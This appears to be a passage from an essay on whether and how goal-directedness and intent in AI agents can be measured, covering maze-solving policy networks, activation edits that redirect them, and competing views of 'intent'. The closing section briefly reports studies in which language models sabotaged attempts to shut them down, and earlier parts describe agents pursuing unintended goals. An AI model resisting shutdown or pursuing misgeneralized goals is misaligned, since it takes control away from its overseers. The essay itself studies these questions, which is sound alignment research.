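*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese from MacDermott's maze. No move then brings the mouse closer to cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, and nobody could tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. Every mouse scores zero, which is also the highest possible score in that maze, so they conclude that, strictly speaking, every mouse is equally directed towards cheese.

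MacDermott and his co-authors have a good answer, because they treat the score as a measure of evidence. A maze without cheese gives no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese, so the investigator should test the mouse in a maze that has some. The investigator must then rely on what the mouse does on other occasions to say what it is doing now, as with Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole.

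Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random movement is again as good as the best strategy. The formula handles this case too. If every policy has the same average utility, the only maximum entropy policy is to choose at random, and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this depends on how one sets up the model, and the score would indeed change if the utility depended on, say, how quickly the mouse fell in. They suggest that Everitt's method might work better. But when the best performance equals random performance, his formula gives 0/0 and therefore no score, which seems right when trying makes no difference.

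Their objection about grain is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want the cheese now, or be just as interested in cheese it could eat only tomorrow. An experimenter can separate any two of these descriptions by finding a situation in which they imply different behaviour, but there will always be finer descriptions to separate. MacDermott's cliff experiment shows that the measure doesn't solve this problem, since a narrower goal fitted the agent's behaviour better than the goal the researchers had designed the agent for.

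For alignment, it may be enough to distinguish between descriptions of a goal only where the difference would matter to people. If a mouse will only ever encounter cheddar, nobody needs to know whether it prefers cheddar to other cheeses. But people rarely know in advance which differences will matter. CoinRun's designers could have made the same argument for not distinguishing between reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level.

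Rajcic and Søgaard also note that MacDermott's measure treats a system as the only agent in its surroundings. If two mice are competing for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. Neither measure can handle such cases in general, which seriously limits their use for AI systems that work with people and with one another.

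Rajcic and Søgaard's last argument is against looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal.

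The experiment doesn't show this, because the weights did contain the information and the probes failed to extract it. Anyone could find out which task a network had learned by giving it a few examples, and its answers depend only on its weights and those examples. The probes also read the weights, whereas researchers usually look at the activity that the weights produce. It is also doubtful that a network which only sorts points into two groups has a goal to find. The result does support the weaker conclusion that a method for finding a goal in one network may not work in another.

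Rajcic and Søgaard think a score on these measures describes how well a particular model fits a system. They do not want researchers to abandon the measures, only to be open about the model's assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the worry that goals are only interpretations by pointing out that such a measure makes the interpretation explicit. This seems a fair reply, because a claim that one goal predicts a system's behaviour better than another, in a stated range of situations, can turn out to be false.

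Rajcic and Søgaard would observe AI systems in realistic simulations instead of measuring their goals. This avoids defining a goal, but people still have to generalize from the simulations to real life. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives mathematical limits on how well anyone can make that generalization from behaviour alone, even if a model of the world guides the agent.

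### Editing a network's target

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues had already redirected a network by editing its internal activity in 2023. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* studied one of the agents that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always within the top-right five-by-five squares. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

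Mini and colleagues found that the agent's pursuit of the cheese depended on the situation. They examined about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the place where the paths divided, they could predict its choice 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent if they always guessed that it would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they allowed for the length of the path to it.

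About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids of numbers, called channels. High values in 11 of these channels marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used this information, Mini's team replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the dividing point in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

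They then changed a single number out of 32,768, and the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the place that corresponded to that number. This did not work everywhere, and it worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels was slightly more effective, but moving the cheese itself was more effective still. They had therefore not found all the ways the network tracked cheese.

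Mini and his co-authors describe these channels as representing a goal. The channels do seem to represent where the cheese is, and after the edit they represent it wrongly. But an inner state can represent where something is without representing it as something to reach. Editing the channels may have changed the represented location without changing the network's tendency to go to cheese, just as a candle under a thermostat's sensor changes the reading but not the set point.

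Another experiment by Mini and his co-authors supports this interpretation. They calculated the difference between the network's activity with cheese in the maze and without it. Subtracting this difference made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the difference represented how much the agent wanted cheese, adding it should have made the agent keener. They also found that subtracting it often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese.

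So the experiments show that the agent represents the target, but not clearly that it represents the goal. Its tendency to approach the target could lie in the learned rules that turn the target's position into a move. Whether or not the channels represent a goal, they are useful because they gave researchers something specific to change.

Later results have been mixed. Bush's team redirected the Sokoban network by editing its planned route. Arghal's team had less success with GPT-OSS-20B. They replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the agent was in a different place. Editing one layer, at the positions where their probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they edited every layer at once, either where the model processed the maze description or just before it answered. Editing every layer at the description is much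 like giving the model a different description, so it does not show where the model stores its goal. The team could read a goal's approximate location from the model but had not found a simple way to change it.

### Three views of the word "intent"

One view is that intent comes in degrees and applies within a limited range of situations. On this view, we could say that the half-hearted mouse weakly intends to get the cheese, and that the CoinRun agent intends to move right on levels like those in the tests. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test of this kind that Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. Part of it grades how well a system keeps to a goal. A purely reactive system scores 0, one that can restate its goal but is easy to divert scores 1, and one that keeps to its goal within a single context scores 2. The test's levels also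 serve as thresholds for managing risk.

With a graded notion, investigators can distinguish failed attempts from weak aims if they measure ability separately, and they can make limited predictions. Its main weakness is that investigators can only measure a system's pursuit of goals they have thought of. It also does not show what to change inside the network, so they may have to retrain and retest the network.

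Others would reserve the word "intent" for goals that a system represents. Okasha's argument points in this direction, and Hubinger and colleagues used a still stricter standard when they defined a mesa-objective by internal search. This view is attractive because a representation could settle which goal a system has when several fit its behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* argues that behaviour alone cannot distinguish an agent from something that imitates one, which is a related reason to look inside the system. It requires that a system's rules for processing information change with its past activity, as a thermostat's do not, but it does not require representation.

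This view has the same drawback as requiring internal search, which is that a heuristic network could competently lead people to a bad outcome and still not count as having intent. The distinction may also not be sharp, since the maze network represented its target but might not have represented its goal.

A third group of researchers prefers to avoid the word "intent". *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) declines to infer intent from a model's outputs without a convincing theory of how the model works inside. It uses terms such as "shutdown avoidance" only as labels for outputs that meet a scoring rule. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) gives an example that supports this caution. Some studies had found that language models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but follow-up work attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions and the exact wording of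 the prompts. That finding might undermine a claim that a model wanted to stay running, but it wouldn't affect a claim about how often the model sabotaged shutdown with a particular prompt.

Predicting what an agent will do in a new situation from a list of test results requires a hypothesis about what the results have in common. "It keeps moving right" is one such hypothesis, and it closely resembles a claim about a goal. Someone who avoids the word "intent" can accept the hypothesis and call it a claim about how the agent generalizes. They can also distinguish the two mice by saying that stronger-smelling cheese would help the one with the poor nose but not the half-hearted one. For a heuristic network, this view and the graded one would lead researchers to run much the same tests, so the choice between them is largely about vocabulary. Whether the network represents a goal is a further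 question about its internals, and the answer affects whether anyone could correct the goal directly.
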